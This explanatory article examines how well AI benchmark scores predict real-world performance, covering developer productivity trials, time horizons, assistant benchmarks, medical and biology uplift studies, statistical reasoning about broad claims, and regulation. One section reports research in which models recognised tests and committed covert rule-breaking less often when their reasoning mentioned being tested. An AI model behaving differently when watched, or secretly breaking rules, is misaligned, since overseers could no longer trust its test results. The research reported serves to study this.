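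This is good evidence that the scores do not carry over, but weaker evidence about gains. Approval also rose from older to newer models, though by about 9.6 points a year less than the automatic score (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only models that had led the field at release. The models also had just one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a repair after comments.

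Cognition, the company behind the AI programming agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark called FrontierCode. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for the original version from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. A solution scores zero if it fails a mandatory requirement, or "blocking criterion". Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the items on a marking list.

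Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks and stricter standards than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines.

| Model | Version 1.1 (%) | Version 2.0 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 50.0 | 23.9 | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | −19.0 |
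| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | −22.7 |

On version 1.1, the six models were within 8 points of one another. On version 2.0 they were spread over almost 22 points, and SWE-2 fell from third to last. A buyer relying on version 1.1 would have thought the models nearly interchangeable. The drop could mean that some models cope badly with larger changes, or that their developers had tuned them to tasks like the earlier ones, but the scores alone don't show which.

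In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in the company's comparison. A model could score about 50% by fully satisfying half the tasks, or by passing every blocking criterion and earning half the marks on each task, so the score is not necessarily the share of its changes that maintainers would merge.

### Whether developers finish sooner

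Even good AI-written code may save no time if a developer has to spend hours explaining the task and checking the result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16 developers and 246 tasks from projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether AI was allowed on each task. Every developer did some tasks with AI allowed and others with it forbidden, so a difference in skill between groups could not explain the result.

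With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, and METR (2026) reports its results alongside the original.

| Trial | Developers | Time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

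The later results suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

If half of a developer's tasks take ten hours with or without AI, and the other half take ten hours without it and two hours with it, AI saves 40% of the total time. But a trial will show no saving if the developer submits only the first kind of task. Because tasks can be selected this way, METR thinks its new estimates probably understate the benefit.

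Self-reported time savings are cheaper to collect than trial data but less reliable. Developers in the original trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points on average. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do low-value work, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough.

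About 2% of the people METR invited by email responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

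METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants could not choose their tasks. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

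In this pilot, a better model clearly helped the people who used it. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot does not measure the total benefit of using AI. Running time is also an unusually clear goal, which makes the task more like a benchmark than most research is.

### Time horizons in other fields

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The chance of success on a task of length t is

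p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where h is the horizon, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averaged about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then complete about 35% of 200-minute tasks and 77% of 25-minute ones. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need tasks of about 20 minutes.

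METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar calculation to nine existing benchmarks and a different method to data on Tesla's self-driving system.

| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through web pages or the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
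| Self-driving | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful figure | Not estimated |

Models were improving in all of these fields, but a programming score in 2025 would have been a very poor guide to how long a model could operate an ordinary desktop. Clumsy tools may explain some of the gap between the two, since misplaced mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined on one computer-use benchmark. The length of a video hardly affected how difficult it was to answer questions about it, because a question about an hour of film may depend on a few seconds of it.

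These estimates are rough because many of the benchmarks had no timings from people attempting the tasks, and METR had to guess β where only an overall score was available. The uncertainty can be large even on METR's own tasks. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

METR expects benchmarks in any field to be easier than the real work, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. The grading standard also matters. According to The Decoder, METR's merge study put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes under the automatic tests and about 8 minutes under the maintainers' judgments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times used to measure task length are closer to those of a new hire or outside contractor. An employee who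 knows the project well might do an "eight-hour" task much faster.

Models' time horizons have grown greatly since 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though they started from a lower level. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one such task, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. That judgement depends on the taste of one organisation's researchers, but much professional work also has to satisfy a few colleagues.

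### Errands and paid projects

ShellBench covers everyday requests, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. Its makers grouped more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants by topic, and developers built 100 tasks from the common patterns. A typical task has a 43-word request and a workspace of 188 files, which may include outdated records and phishing emails.

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) gives the November 2026 results for 12 models in five test setups, with 53,100 runs. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. It completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% in all three. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a December update with 19 models and 84,600 attempts, in which the best score was still 62.5%.

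For 90 of the tasks, an answer passes only if it meets every requirement on a list, which typically has seven or eight. A model that met each requirement 94% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 63% of these tasks.

In one task, the assistant recommends a restaurant for a group dinner and names the files it based the choice on. Of 846 attempts in the December study, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because they left out a required source. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. The request asked for the sources, and they let a user check the answer, but most of the failed answers would have satisfied a user who only wanted a restaurant.

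Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports safety failures, such as revealing private information in an email, in 15.7% of the November attempts. A weakness of the grading is that GPT-6.1 Sol, which judged the answers, also helped create and check the tasks and was one of the models tested, finishing third.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as product design, animation and architecture. Its main measure is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

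The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The index has 240 projects, so the top score rose from 6 projects to 38. Some of the gain came from better agent software, and even newer models may score higher.

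Recent models have therefore improved on long, untidy projects that no program can grade, although from a very low starting point. Fable 5 would still have disappointed the client on about five out of six projects in this set.

### Patients, beginners and a hospital alarm

A case in medicine showed the risk of untested transfer before chatbots arrived. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, to warn staff of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would get 0.5.

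Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the sepsis model on 38,455 stays at a Michigan hospital system and found an AUC of 0.63. About 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. At the alarm threshold they studied, the model would have flagged about 181 of those 1,000 stays, including only 22 of the 66 with sepsis. Staff would have had to investigate about eight alarms for each case the model caught, and it would have missed two-thirds of cases. The study covered only one hospital system, but anyone deciding whether to use the model there needed this test.

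How well a chatbot works in practice depends partly on the person using it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

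When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the group without an assigned model. Participants often left out important symptoms and did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions.

All three models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. But a higher score on medical exams would not have solved the problem, because the models already had most of the knowledge they needed. A developer would have to test a newer model in conversations with real people to find out whether those conversations had improved.

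In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks related to making a virus from genetic material. AI models already did well on written biology tests, which had raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a weapon.

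In the trial, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. That is about four people compared with five, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It cannot rule out a moderate benefit from those models, or a large one from the much stronger models of late 2026.

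### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests have an extra problem, because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Developers often test safety by inventing a situation, such as an office where the model could hide a mistake, and counting how often it misbehaves. That count predicts behaviour in a real office only if the model acts the same way in both.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models to judge how likely each was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro could often tell the two apart, though less reliably than people could (an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92). However, the researchers asked it directly, and a model may not consider the question unprompted.

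In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that recognising a test affects how models behave. They trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became less common if it mentioned a test and more common if it did not.

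The training may still have helped, but some of the improvement could disappear in situations that look real. Both studies tested models from 2025, so their figures may not apply to current ones. More capable models could be better at spotting tests, which would make a low rate of misbehaviour harder to interpret.

### When a test understates ability

Flawed tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI points out that programmers usually write the tests in a software project to check one particular change. When a benchmark reuses those tests, they may reject a different solution that works just as well.

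How often tests reject acceptable repairs depends on the tasks. In METR's merge study, four maintainers also reviewed rejected repairs for 27 faults, and would have accepted a repair for only one of those faults. OpenAI's audit found far more faulty grading, but only among problems that its model kept failing. For typical problems in METR's three projects, the automatic tests were too lenient much more often than they were too strict.

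A poor test setup can understate a model's ability more than strict grading does. In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in one setup and 53.2% in another. Among the five best models, the choice of setup typically changed the score more than the choice of model did, with a median spread of 9.6 points across setups and 7.9 across models. The memory settings in ARC-AGI-3 made an even larger difference. Someone who tried a strong model only in unsuitable software could wrongly conclude that it was not ready for the job.

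The reply is strongest for trials with people, which take so long that better models are often available by the time the results appear. METR measured its 19% slowdown with tools from early 2025, so the figure is not an estimate of the effect of tools available in late 2026.

Records of finished work can be more current. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into Codex, OpenAI's public programming tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of the days that people contributed, their output would have taken more than 24 hours without AI.

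The estimates come from AI models and could be too high, and the study does not establish that AI caused the increase. Codex contributors also know the tools unusually well. But all of these changes went into a working product, and half of the test-passing repairs in METR's merge study would not have met that standard.

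## How much evidence does a broad claim need?

A developer who concludes from gains on eight programming benchmarks that a new model is better at programming is treating the eight as a sample from a much larger set of programming tasks. Even if the gains on those benchmarks are measured exactly, they may give only a rough idea of the gain across the larger set, just as a poll of eight voters gives only a rough idea of how everyone else will vote.

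### Eight benchmarks as a sample

Suppose the new model beats the old one by 10, 4, 3, 2 and 2 points on five of the benchmarks and loses by 1, 1 and 3 points on the other three. The mean gain is 2 points, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the gains vary, is 4. Each benchmark has a limited number of questions, so each gain has a standard error of 0.5 points.

For a claim about these eight benchmarks alone, only the error on each gain matters. The standard error of the mean is 0.5/√8, or about 0.18, which gives a 95% interval of

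2 ± 1.96 × 0.18, or 1.65 to 2.35

The new model is clearly better on average across these eight. For a claim about programming in general, a different eight benchmarks would have given different gains, so the spread between benchmarks matters too. The standard error is now 4/√8, or about 1.41. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.36, because eight values give only a rough estimate of the spread:

2 ± 2.36 × 1.41, or −1.3 to 5.3

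These results are therefore compatible with a new model that is slightly worse at programming overall. Longer benchmarks would barely help, because the error on each gain contributes only 0.25 of the total variance of 16. More benchmarks would help. If the mean and the spread stayed the same, it would take 18 of them for the interval to exclude zero. (NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy applies the same reasoning to the questions within one benchmark.)

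The second interval assumes that the eight benchmarks are a random sample of the domain, but researchers tend to use benchmarks that are free, well known and easy to score automatically. If models improve faster on tasks with checkable answers, the mean gain will overstate the gain across programming as a whole, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind will not correct this bias.

Benchmarks that share sources cause a further problem. Suppose the gains on any two of them tend to miss the domain's average in the same direction, with a correlation of ρ. Then k benchmarks are worth only

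k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, eight benchmarks are worth about 2.6, and no number of them could be worth more than 3.3. Similar benchmarks also produce similar gains, so the measured spread is too small and the interval looks narrower than it should.

### Three checks on a leading model

AI papers often call the model with the best average score "state of the art". At major conferences, more than 30% of papers frequently make this claim in their abstracts, according to Oh (2026), in *Position*. Readers may take the phrase to mean that the lead is large, that it appears on most tasks and that it does not depend on a few of them. Oh turned these three expectations into checks on any pair of models:

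- **Effect size** is the mean gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. It should be above 0.2.
- **Win rate** is the share of datasets on which the leader does better. It should be above 60%.
- **Breakdown point** is the smallest share of datasets whose removal would cost the leader its higher average. It should be above 20%.

In the invented example, the effect size is 2/4, or 0.5, and the win rate is five out of eight, or 62.5%. Removing the three largest gains would turn the average negative, so the breakdown point is 37.5%. The new model passes all three checks.

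Oh applied them to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair of the top 20 models (14 for the two forecasting leaderboards). The last column shows the share of pairs that differed significantly in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

| Leaderboard | Subject | Datasets or topics | Pairs failing a check (%) | Pairs that differ significantly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Exam questions | 57 | 39 | 75 |
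| Open VLM | Images and text | 29 | 42 | 64 |
| LiveBench | Language tasks | 21 | 44 | 49 |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 46 | 9 |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54 | 36 |
| TabArena, regression | Predicting numbers from tables | 13 | 58 | 38 |
| TabArena, multiclass | Sorting table rows into several classes | 8 | 59 | 7 |
| TabArena, binary | Sorting table rows into two classes | 30 | 61 | 44 |
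| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting | 72 | 62 | 58 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecasting | 72 | 75 | 65 |

The average failure rate is 54%, but on four of the ten leaderboards most pairs passed. The leaderboards are also not all independent, since three come from TabArena and two from TSFM-Bench. The two TSFM-Bench leaderboards use the same models and forecasting data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the error measure. Their failure rates differ by 13 points because squaring the errors lets one unusual dataset dominate the average.

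A pair can differ significantly and still fail a check, as at least 39% of the pairs in the last row did.

The thresholds are lenient for a claim about a whole domain. The invented example passes all three checks even though the interval for the domain includes zero. The usual test statistic is the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of datasets, so an effect size of 0.2 on eight datasets gives 0.57, when a significant result would need about 2.4. Oh answers the objection that the thresholds are too strict by saying that they are the usual minimums in statistics and that earlier researchers had recommended a win rate of 75%. The failure rate on HELM MMLU also stayed above 30% when Oh relaxed one threshold at a time, but this is weak evidence against the objection because every pair still had to pass the other two checks.

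It is fairer to criticise the choice of pairs. Closely ranked models will often fail, and beating the 16th-placed model doesn't make the 15th state of the art. But on HELM MMLU the failures were most common among the top ten, where the leader was 0.07 percentage points ahead of the runner-up.

Another objection is that people choosing a model need only the average. Oh accepts that averages help to find good models but denies that they show broad superiority. A school that picks a chemistry tutor by its average MMLU score may get a model that is weak at chemistry. The average is the right guide for users whose work has the same mix of tasks as the benchmark, even if the win rate is low. Few users have such a mix, and a table of separate results would serve the others better.

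Oh also argues that adding tasks would not make rankings firmer, because tasks in one benchmark share sources and designs. As evidence, Oh reports that the failure rate on HELM MMLU was about the same with 7 subjects as with 57. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's effect size and win rate against a rival do not tend to rise as subjects are added, even if the subjects are fully independent. Adding independent subjects would still narrow the interval for the domain.

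### Faults in the benchmarks and the comparisons

*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 recent language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons. Such tests are needed when scores differ by one or two points, but hardly when they differ by 30 points on thousands of questions.

Statistics cannot fix the other faults that Bean and colleagues describe. Roughly half of the benchmarks tested something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition, and only half justified the claim that they measured what they were meant to. The 38% that reused existing benchmarks or exams have a higher risk of contamination. There may be no uncontested definition of reasoning, but a team can at least state which definition it used.

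Even a claim about a single benchmark can fail if the comparison is unfair. Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that analyse evaluations in fields such as vision, language and recommender systems. They call a comparison *internally valid* if it is sound on the benchmark in question, whatever happens elsewhere. The same faults recurred across fields:

- **Different implementations.** The best code for one reinforcement-learning algorithm scored nearly 2,000 on a simulated task, while another version of the same algorithm scored 500.
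- **Unstated scoring settings.** BLEU, a common score for machine translation, can vary by 1.8 points with settings that papers often leave out. On one dataset, 0.14 points separated the best two systems.
- **Weak opponents.** In recommender systems, a carefully tuned version of an old method, matrix factorisation, outperformed all the newer methods in the comparison.
- **Duplicates.** One in ten test pictures in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered performance by up to 14% in relative terms.

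Reusing the same test sets for years caused less overfitting than expected, with little or none on ImageNet, on several other popular benchmarks, or in more than 100 public competitions.

Liao and colleagues gathered papers that examine evaluations critically, so their review is good evidence of which faults recur, but not of how common they are. Any fault in a narrow comparison also weakens a broad claim based on it. For example, if a method beats its rivals only because its inventors tuned it more than the rival methods, we have no reason to expect it to beat them on other data.

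### From a score to a claim

In applying validity theory to benchmarks, Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of a conclusion that someone draws from a score, so the same benchmark can support one conclusion and not another. They write this as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models, A for the extra assumptions and I for the conclusion. The broader the conclusion, the more assumptions it needs. They recommend splitting a claim into steps, listing the conditions for each step, looking for evidence on both sides, and then narrowing the claim to fit the evidence.

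| Step | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The score holds for new items from the same source | The items are independent of the model and of one another, and there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It holds on other relevant benchmarks | Scores are similar on related problems and data, and one scoring rule is informative about others |
| Conceptualisation | It holds for the task itself | The problem, the data and the scoring rule capture what the task involves |
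| Predictability | No model could do much better | The models are varied, the dataset is large, and it records the features that matter |
| Decision | People should act on the score for some purpose | The rule for acting reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and does no wider harm |

Their main example is the claim that progress on ImageNet was progress in image classification. The generalisation step is well supported, because results on the rebuilt test set showed no sign of increasing overfitting. The extrapolation step holds for model rankings but not for accuracy.

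Evidence for the conceptualisation step is mixed. ImageNet's makers picked the 1,000 classes largely at random from more than 5,000, then added 90 breeds of dog to make the test harder. About a fifth of the pictures have several plausible labels, but the benchmark accepts only one. Under the rule that allowed five guesses, a model shown a miniature schnauzer sitting in a street would get no credit for "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer", "mailbox", "street sign" and "Irish terrier", although all five are sensible.

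Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore narrow the claim to rankings. For strong models on retinal photographs, even that claim is too broad.

The predictability step matters for claims that something is beyond AI. Freiesleben and Zezulka's example is the Fragile Families Challenge, which asked researchers to use a 15-year survey of more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, the best of 160 models scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for material hardship. Such outcomes may be inherently hard to predict, but the survey may also have been too small or missed something important. A low score on an AI benchmark calls for the same caution, because changing the settings can raise it greatly, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

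### An advertised accuracy of 98.3%

Regulators have begun to ask for some of the same evidence. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, issued a final order against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. On its website, Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other systems, and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

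The FTC's *Complaint* gives a different account. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, and made it public. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3% from the students' results on academic text. It neither trained the model nor tested it on the marketing copy that its customers typically submitted.

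The students had also published results for other kinds of writing. On a mix of human-written and AI-written non-academic texts, the model was right 74.5% of the time at best. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written non-academic texts.

The 53.2% figure leaves out the human-written texts, so the FTC's press release was too harsh in calling 53% the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, as was the complaint in comparing its performance to a coin toss. If half the texts were human-written and both figures came from the same test, the tool correctly identified about 96% of the human-written texts, while a coin toss would wrongly flag half of them. The tool's real accuracy was still far below the advertised one.

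The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Workado for 20 years from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim. The company must keep its test data and a record of any steps it took to separate training data from test data. It must also keep any documents on why the test data are "sufficient and appropriate given the expected use cases". In validity theory, such documents record the case for extrapolation.

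The FTC commissioners approved the order 3-0 and declined requests from two advocacy groups to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The order is a settlement in which Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it binds only that company. The claim was also unusually easy to check because it gave a precise figure, whereas a claim of "advanced reasoning" gives a regulator much less to compare with the evidence.

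### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for both AI systems and what companies tell buyers about them. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lives. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backup systems. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and by what measure. *Recital 74*, a part of the Act's introductory text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, ties the appropriate level to a system's intended purpose and urges providers to avoid misleading statements about performance.

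Article 15 sets no minimum score, names no test, and does not specify which data the stated accuracy should come from. Finck (2025) interprets the article's robustness and cybersecurity requirements as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and finds shortcomings in how the Act expresses them.

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail, but most do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management. Partly because of the delay, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

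For general-purpose models, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter on safety covers only the most advanced models, and its requirements for evaluation are more specific than Article 15's. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies commit to:

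- evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility;
- tests that give a model tools and software like those it is expected to have in use;
- methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model or of the model deceiving its testers;
- adequate time for the evaluators, with at least 20 working days as the example for most risks;
- evaluations by qualified outsiders as well as the company's own staff.

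A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. These commitments concern severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyber-attacks. They do not cover a product announcement's claim that a model reasons well, although the same evidence would be useful there.

### Matching evidence to claims

Claims about a benchmark result range from claims about the test items themselves to claims about use outside any test, and each kind needs a different minimum of evidence. The number of sources or tasks needed depends on how much results vary between them, so no fixed number is enough for every claim. A claim that one model is better than another needs results for both under the same conditions. A claim that some training caused an improvement needs a controlled comparison of the kind that earned the top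 two grades in He and Xu's review of robot learning.

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | For the animal-photo classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. These test items | The score, the scoring rule and the test setup | The share of test photographs it named correctly, and how strict the species labels were |
| 2. New items from the same source | Enough randomly drawn items that played no part in building the model, with an interval for the score | A few hundred unrelated photographs from the same cameras |
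| 3. The same task from another source | Labelled data from that source. For sources in general, a sample of sources and an interval that allows for the differences between them | Labelled photographs from the new park, or from many parks |
| 4. Another task in the domain | A direct test of that task. For the whole domain, tasks sampled from a stated range, with separate results and an interval across tasks | Photographs labelled "feeding" or "resting" |
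| 5. Another domain | A direct test in each domain named. If the claim credits earlier training, results with and without it over several training runs | Accuracy on chest X-rays with and without earlier training on animals |
| 6. Use outside any test | A comparison of real work with and without the system, including the cost of its errors | Rangers' decisions with and without the classifier |
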